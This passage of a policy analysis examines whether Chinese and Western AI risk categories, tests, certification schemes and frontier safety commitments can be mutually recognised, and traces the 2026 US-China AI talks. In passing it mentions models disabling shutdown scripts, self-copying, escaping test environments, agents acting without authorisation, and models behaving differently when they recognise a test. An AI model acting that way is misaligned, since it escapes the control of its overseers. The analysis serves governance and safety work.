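Grading is probably a bigger problem than chance. A model with a true rate of 93% almost never fails by chance. But if a second laboratory's graders reject three more answers in every hundred, its measured rate falls to 90% and it has roughly an even chance of passing. A gap of that size between graders in two countries seems quite plausible for questions about violence or medical advice, even though the graders might well agree on which category each question belongs to.

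### Why a valid pass doesn't settle a capability threshold

Even if both laboratories agree on everything and the model passes, they still don't know what the model can do at its best, which is what matters for a capability threshold.

The test in GB/T 45654 is meant to reward refusals. A refusal normally counts as acceptable because it contains none of the 31 prohibited kinds of content. A model that could design a working cyberattack but refuses therefore gets the same credit as one that cannot design one.

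Raising the pass mark wouldn't solve this. A model that gives no unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one unacceptable answer. Even a failure rate of zero would apply only to the model with its refusals intact.

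An authority that wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold needs a different test as well as a different pass mark. It could reasonably accept a foreign GB/T 45654 result as evidence of what that standard measures, but disregard it when assessing weapons risk.

### Access and trust

Developers have good reason to want mutual recognition, because one test that ten governments accept costs less than ten separate tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that companies won't want to provide access in many tailored ways or undergo repeated evaluations that produce the same evidence.

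A proper capability test may require a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or information about how the company trained it. An American company would hesitate to give either to a laboratory linked to the Chinese state, and the US government might forbid it. Alibaba would have similar concerns about an American government laboratory testing one of its closed models. For biological weapons, the test questions and answers may be dangerous, so the laboratories can't simply publish them to prove that the test was sound.

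Technical verification might eventually make mutual recognition easier. Qiao and colleagues propose exploring privacy-preserving audits and hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of what it ran. A laboratory could then prove that it gave an agreed test to a model with a particular fingerprint, without handing over the weights. But it couldn't prove that it had tried hard to find the danger, which is what a foreign authority most needs to know when a test finds none.

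Access would be just as difficult if China adopted the EU's categories tomorrow.

### The Common Criteria precedent

IT security offers a close precedent. The Common Criteria, published as the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, give governments a shared way to specify and test the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory evaluates the product and a national scheme certifies it. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, some members issue certificates that the others accept, while "consuming" members only accept them. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still recognises those of other members, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

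China has adopted the standard. Code of China's *GB/T 18336.2-2024* (2024) lists the first part of the Chinese text as identical ("IDT") to the 2022 international edition. China issued that part in April 2024 to replace a 2015 version, and it took effect that November, according to Code of China's *Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2024).

But China hasn't joined the arrangement. *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, a guide from the standard's users' forum, CCUF, leaves China off its list of signatories and names it as a country that may use the standard outside the arrangement. The list isn't fully up to date, but no official announcement through the end of 2025 reported that China had joined. The announcements did report that Jordan, Belgium, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus joined between December 2024 and August 2025, bringing the total to 36.

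China and the members therefore share definitions, test categories and much of the method, but don't recognise each other's certificates under the arrangement. This is the best available evidence that matching TC260's categories to foreign ones wouldn't be enough for mutual recognition. It is less clear why China isn't a member. It may never have applied, or may have expected a refusal.

One likely reason is who runs these schemes. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists the American scheme's address as a Department of Defense office at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency is also based. Evaluators may need detailed design information, and a certificate can give a vendor access to government buyers. Governments are more careful about who certifies security products such as firewalls than about who certifies household goods such as kettles, and frontier AI seems closer to the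 security products.

Rival countries can both be members, though, as India and Pakistan are. A multilateral arrangement lets two hostile governments accept the same rules without negotiating a separate deal with each other.

Even friendly governments are cautious about recognising each other's evaluations. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains that since 2014 members have generally had to recognise certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels. They go further only for products evaluated against a jointly developed set of requirements. The previous limit was the fourth level. Governments that accept only fairly basic checks of a firewall from their allies are unlikely to accept a rival's finding that an AI model can't help make a weapon.

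Identical standards can also diverge as new editions appear. ISO/IEC's *Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2026) is a new edition of one part of the standard, while China's text follows the 2022 version. AI tests change much faster than these standards, so any agreement would need a procedure for updating the tests.

### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

Article 39 of the EU AI Act lets the EU authorise assessment bodies from another country to do the work of European ones, if the EU has an agreement with that country and the bodies meet equivalent requirements. The EU has agreements on conformity assessment with several countries, including the United States and Japan, but no general one with China.

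Even with an agreement, a Chinese body would test against European rules. The EU would recognise the tester, not the Chinese standard, so TC260's categories wouldn't apply.

The provision is also limited to the Act's high-risk track, where providers may assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, such as screening job applicants. Outside assessors matter mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need inspection, such as medical devices. The separate rules for powerful general-purpose models rely on the provider's own evaluations and the AI Office's supervision, so a Chinese laboratory could not certify a frontier model under Article 39.

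### What a crosswalk can do

A crosswalk is much easier to produce than a recognition agreement. NIST has published crosswalks between its AI Risk Management Framework and documents from partner countries, including Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and Japan's guidelines for business. There doesn't appear to be an official crosswalk for TC260's Framework.

These tables show that two documents cover the same subject, but not that a system that satisfies one would satisfy the other. For example, both might require robustness, but one might require a test and the other a written policy.

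METR (2025) offers a more exact approach. It annotated its example safety framework to show the source of each passage, so a company can see what the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 each add. Evaluators could annotate a Chinese test report in the same way, without any government's permission, to show which results meet a European requirement, which matter only under Chinese rules, and which are missing. This would be more useful than a table pairing "inherent risk" with "model risk".

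### China's role in international standards

China could also help write common tests through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Beijing Review's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Twenty-nine are foundational standards in areas such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The figure comes from China's market regulator and is evidence of influence more than of agreement on frontier safety, because many of these standards, such as one for smart water management, can't be used to test a model for hacking ability.

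The regulator also announced that China and several other countries had jointly developed a guideline on the risks of generative AI, which it called the first international standards proposal on governing the technology. It gave deepfakes and model "poisoning" as examples of common risks. TC260 treats poisoning as an inherent risk, while deepfakes are a matter of misuse, but this distinction evidently didn't stop the partners from working on both. However, the guideline is still a proposal, and it offers guidance on managing risks rather than a test with a pass mark.

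China takes part in this work mainly through SAC/SC42, a subcommittee separate from TC260 that handles AI standards and the related international activity. SESEC (2026) reports that at its second Standards Week, the subcommittee kept existing priorities, such as embodied intelligence and protocols for agents, and added two: grading the intelligence of devices and assessing how mature companies are in their use of AI. SESEC sees a shift towards applications that bring industry tangible profits, balanced against quality and safety. TC260's risk categories may therefore have less influence on China's international proposals than their prominence at home suggests.

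The IEC may offer a more promising route to recognition. IECEE planned a task force on conformity assessment and certification for AI, according to a presentation by the Chinese standards institute CESI that SESEC (2025) published. China already has a vote in IECEE, and its laboratories know the system. The task force was meant to assess how AI affects the existing certification system, so it would probably start with AI in electrical products rather than frontier models.

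Chinese testers have also sought recognition outside the IEC. China Daily reports that CAERI, a Chinese car-testing institute, signed an agreement with Green NCAP, a European programme that rates cars' environmental performance. They plan to first align their tests of energy consumption and charging, and then recognise each other's results. The same order makes sense for AI, though a model's tendency to deceive is far harder to measure than a car's energy use.

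### Does the Chinese division help or hinder?

Separating inherent risks from other risks could help mutual recognition, using IECEE's national differences as a model. China and its partners could agree on a technical core covering inherent risks such as backdoors, data poisoning and weak robustness, and leave each country to add its own rules on content and use. China could still test for separatist content, and Europe for discrimination in hiring. TC260 also states in version 3.0 that it wants closer alignment of technical standards across borders, and shared engineering tests would be a natural place to begin.

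But China's technical core already includes content rules. TC260 lists "illegal information" among the possible results of improper training data, which is an inherent risk. *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a related draft standard translated by Georgetown's CSET, goes further by defining safety to include both people's physical safety and censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. China has since issued a final version, which may differ. A foreign authority that recognised a certificate for "safe training data" could unintentionally endorse political censorship. The core also contains the supply-chain entry on foreign export controls.

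Negotiators could recognise only part of the category, accepting a backdoor test but not the content filter or the supply chain. This would work if the laboratory reported each result separately, but the Standardization Administration of China sets a single 90% mark for all 31 risks in GB/T 45654, so a foreign authority can't exclude the political questions from a "pass" result. If the laboratory released its scores by risk, the authority could use those for discrimination or privacy and disregard the rest. It would then be accepting test data rather than a certificate, which is probably as far as recognition could go at first.

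A core made up only of inherent risks would also cover badly labelled training data but leave out two of the dangers that most concern foreign governments. These are help with weapons and the spread of hacking skills, which TC260 classes as application risks. Negotiators would do better to choose tests one by one from both the inherent and application categories. They could start with hacking, where the methods are already similar, and with the model's response to a shutdown order, which TC260 classes as inherent.

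## Shared frontier safety commitments

A shared test shows both sides what a model can do, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result. To create that obligation, companies or governments need a commitment with four parts: a list of risks, a trigger for action, a promised action and a way to check that everyone keeps the promise.

Suppose American and Chinese developers agreed on a rule about models' hacking ability. If a model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in at least three of ten attempts, its developer would have to remove that ability before publishing the weights. A foreign institute would be allowed to repeat the test. Kimi K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts, would be below the limit.

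TC260's boundary between inherent and application risk does not affect this trigger, because the model completes the same number of attempts however the risk is classified. It also does not affect the repeat test, which depends on access to the model.

The Chinese definition of inherent AI risk can cause shared commitments to omit some risks or assign duties to the wrong company. A promise to control "inherent risks" would not cover a model that helps people with hacking or weapons, and a promise to prevent "misuse" would not cover a model that breaks into outside systems by itself. The duty to act could fall on the company that runs a chatbot, although only the developer can decide not to publish the model's weights. Negotiators can avoid both problems by naming each risk and the company responsible for it.

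### The Seoul and Chinese industry commitments

Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. According to Zhang and colleagues, three are Chinese: Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. The others include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. Another body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, presented an updated version in July 2025, and five companies that hadn't signed the first signed this one.

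| Part of the commitment | Seoul | Chinese industry |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | "Severe risks" from frontier models or systems | Security vulnerabilities and other risks; since 2025, also abuse in "frontier fields" |
| Assessment | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Before public release, with tests throughout the model's life |
| Trigger | Thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Apparently none |
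| Action | Don't develop or deploy the model if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold | Fix problems promptly |

The clauses on assessment are similar. Both groups promised to assess models before release, and the Chinese companies specifically promised alignment checks and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The Seoul and Chinese commitments differ more on what happens after a bad result. Companies that signed in Seoul must decide in advance how much risk is too much, and stop if they can't stay below that level. Zhang and colleagues quote no such threshold from either Chinese version. They also recommend that Chinese regulators require thresholds, which suggests that the companies haven't promised them. Quick repair makes sense for a defect such as a jailbreak. It is less suitable for a dangerous ability, because a model that can plan a cyberattack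 may be working as its developer intended.

The 2025 clause moves the Chinese text closer to addressing frontier risks, but it covers only the "abuse" of AI systems, which TC260 would class as application risk. A model could disable its own shutdown script without anyone abusing it, and for that danger the signatories would have to rely on their earlier promise of alignment checks. In this case, the boundary between inherent and application risk affects what companies have promised, and adding one sentence on loss of control would close the gap.

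### Who has published a framework

The three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul accepted thresholds and promised to publish their safety frameworks without first agreeing with anyone on how to classify risks. By December 2025, none of the three had published a framework. The other 17 signatories did better, but five of them hadn't published one either.

Other evidence from China also shows more promises than published results. Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published results from risk evaluations. The Shanghai framework, now in version 2.0 (July 2026), remains the closest Chinese equivalent to a company safety policy, but it doesn't bind commercial developers.

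Some Chinese companies now act much as a safety framework would require. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot trimmed Kimi K3.1 Pro. But unless the companies publish a threshold, outsiders cannot know what test result would have stopped either release.

A published framework doesn't necessarily answer that question either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published them, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The reviewers, most of them from the non-profit SaferAI, also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

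| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The lowest combined score is for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting the trigger. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Most of these companies are American and name similar dangers, so different risk categories can't explain their vague triggers.

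The scores measure only what companies wrote, and companies may be more or less careful in practice than their documents suggest. Still, a foreign government can hold a company only to what it has written. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies kept wide discretion over major decisions such as pausing development, often by using phrases like "as appropriate". Several also judged risk relative to their competitors, which would allow them all to lower their standards together.

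Since that review, at least one leading company has weakened its promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems, according to Zhang and colleagues. A company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. METR's policy director worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training suggests that thresholds can still influence a company.

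### Thresholds in China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues propose a way for China to require such thresholds without adopting a foreign list of risk categories. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, which officials have used for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. In February 2025, the national emergency plan listed AI security among the hazards that need monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260 later used the same four phases in its guidelines for emergencies in generative AI services.

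| Phase | What the proposal would add |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Developers set capability thresholds and choose the safeguards for each one in advance |
| Monitoring and early warning | Developers test regularly for dangerous abilities; computing providers watch for AI that copies itself |
| Response and rescue | Developers restrict or suspend the model and report the incident |
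| Recovery and reconstruction | Developers investigate without seeking to punish, revise their safeguards and rehearse past incidents |

Frontier safety policies, meaning company frameworks, would make up most of the first two phases. The CAC could refuse to register a generative AI service unless the company had such a policy and its model had passed dangerous-capability tests. Companies already keep documents and run assessments under GB/T 45654, so they would add the policy to those documents and severe risks to those assessments. At a minimum, the policy would set several thresholds above the model's current abilities and name the extra safeguards for each.

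In a February 2024 draft of its generative AI requirements, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. None of these risks is among the 31 in the national standard that followed.

The proposal largely avoids having to classify risks because its four phases sort measures by when people take them. Nobody has to decide whether a danger is inherent before preparing for it. Zhang and colleagues also define a catastrophe by the harm it does, with a threshold of at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They consider this consistent with both the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and the definition in California's SB 53.

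An episode from early 2026 supports this approach. Chinese technology companies and local governments had rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. MIIT warned through its vulnerability database that the agent might act without authorisation because of misleading instructions, configuration defects or a malicious takeover. TC260's definitions could class some of these causes as inherent risks and others not, but the same measures covered them all. Regulators restricted the agent at state-owned companies and government agencies, and the industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents and shut down any that behaved abnormally.

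Categories matter again when a company reports an incident. TC260's emergency guidelines sort incidents into ten types, taken from an existing standard, and four severity levels. Two companies could file the same escape under different types, but the severity level should matter more for the response.

A larger weakness is that the proposal would have the same gap as GB/T 45654, so a developer that offered no public service could cross every threshold without filing anything. Zhang and colleagues also suggest putting the duty into a future AI law that covers frontier developers, which could close this gap.

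They concede that thresholds work best for foreseeable and measurable dangers, and that a company that audits itself may underreport. They also do not specify who would set the thresholds. If each Chinese company chose its own, as companies do under SB 53, a foreign government would have to compare many different limits and would have no single Chinese commitment to match.

### The declarations and organisations of 2026

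In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which TC260 names in version 3.0 of the Framework. Its purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI development, according to Qiao and colleagues. These are too general for a developer to use in deciding when to stop. The chair of the World AI Conference issued a more specific statement at the same time, calling for technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and international mechanisms to manage crises. This language is much closer to China's emergency system than to TC260's risk categories.

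Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the new organisation would represent China and its allies abroad, including at the United Nations, while the CAC kept to its own regulatory system at home. If so, the Chinese officials who negotiate commitments may have little need for TC260's categories.

Scientists from both countries have agreed on a research agenda. Casper and Mindermann led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Some work at Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and CAICT, and others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but all took part as individuals. The paper divides the research into assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems after deployment, and preparing society for failures.

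Several priorities in the consensus would help negotiators write a commitment. It calls for developers to test what an open-weight model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm. It also calls for loss-of-control tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested, and for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk from biological and chemical weapons. The need for thresholds shows how much scientific work remains before the trigger for a commitment can be fully defined. Casper and Mindermann stress that the consensus "is not a policy document", and they note that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. On this view, companies lack incentives and accountability as well as knowledge.

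Western initiatives from the autumn come closer to commitments, but none includes both the United States and China. Under the White House accord of September, six American companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November, but the United States and China did not. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

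### What 24 countries are ready to do

Qiao and colleagues' report for the World Internet Conference, also from November, is the best evidence on whether governments could carry out a shared commitment. Its contributors include staff of MiniMax, one of the Seoul signatories that had published no framework. Qiao and colleagues rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information through August 2026.

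| Capability | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Watching for signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Disclosure and records of safety commitments | More than 40% |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Emergency response and review | About 40% |
| Red teaming and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Cross-border alerts and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter |

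Governments are better prepared to notice a danger than to tell one another about it. The ratings are rough because they depend on what countries publish, so they would miss a confidential hotline. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, so the world is probably less prepared than the table suggests.

Qiao and colleagues describe the Chinese, American and European frameworks as complementary and want a system that maps risks from one to another. They don't treat the differences in categories as the main obstacle to coordination. Most of their recommendations concern evidence and follow-up. To check a company's promise, they suggest reviewing its commitments, testing how its systems behave, and using technical verification.

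### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, and at a Beijing summit in May 2026 the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the view of former American officials that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That prospect gives Washington a reason to talk even without trust, but it also encourages Beijing to reveal little.

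The talks resumed in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue, apparently not counting the one in Geneva. Officials proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. They reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but agreed on the notification system and on further talks. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

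On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would advance at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still said the next round was set for that month.

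The alert channel is the closest thing the two governments have to a shared commitment. Each side has promised to warn the other about a serious incident, but what would trigger a warning is unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

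Existing incident-reporting rules could supply a trigger. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53 allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines depend on what happened and how severe it was, so a developer doesn't have to determine whether the cause was inherent before reporting.

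### Categories, convergence and rivalry

The strongest Chinese argument for agreeing on definitions first comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published in October, put shared standards for classifying and grading risk at the top of its list for the November talks. It argued that if China and the United States can't agree on what counts as a "major risk", they can't coordinate anything that depends on the term.

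This is a good argument about what should trigger an alert. If China alerted the United States only after people had died, while the United States sent an alert whenever a model left its test environment, each government might think the other was hiding incidents or exaggerating them. But the commentary's examples, which situations count as major and which model behaviours count as severe loss of control, are both questions of severity. TC260 grades severity separately from origin, so the two countries could settle these questions without discussing the boundary between inherent and application risk.

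The Seoul commitments are also evidence against the idea that different risk categories prevent agreement. Chinese and Western companies signed the same text in May 2024, four months before TC260 published its Framework. They could sign partly because the text was vague about what would trigger the commitments and let each company set its own thresholds. That vagueness later made it hard to tell whether any company had kept its commitments.

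Recent convergence on loss of control makes it much easier to agree on a list of risks. TC260 now lists its prevention among the Framework's governing principles, the EU's Code names it, and scientists from both countries study it together. The convergence helps less with agreeing on what developers will do. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, and most companies described research they hoped to do. Governments may therefore agree most readily on a danger that developers can promise little action against. Alerts are an exception, since a company can report that a model has escaped without knowing how to prevent another escape.

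Rivalry explains more of what has happened so far than differences in risk categories do. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because they might weaken American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Lim and Kok describe mutual distrust and accusations of AI theft. A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Adopting the same risk categories would not remove any of these complaints.

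Under its changed policy, Anthropic wouldn't promise to pause while its American rivals carried on, even though it shares a language, a government and much of its risk vocabulary with them. An agreement between American and Chinese companies would face the same problem, with less trust and weaker ways to check compliance. The promise to hold back a model's weights, as in the hacking example, would also hurt a Chinese company whose business depends on open models, while an American company that keeps its weights private would give up nothing.

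Rivalry doesn't rule out every agreement, however. The two governments agreed on an alert channel during a trade dispute, and experts quoted by Lim and Kok see room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management. A country gives up little by sending an alert, and the alert helps the country that receives it. Alerts are also fairly easy to check afterward, at least when the incident affects systems outside the company, as the Hugging Face breach did.

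Limits on release would be harder. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary for Caixin, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A developer that honoured such a duty might delay a product while a foreign rival's was already on sale, so each government would want proof that the other country's developers were waiting too. That proof would be difficult to get for models that never leave a company's own servers.
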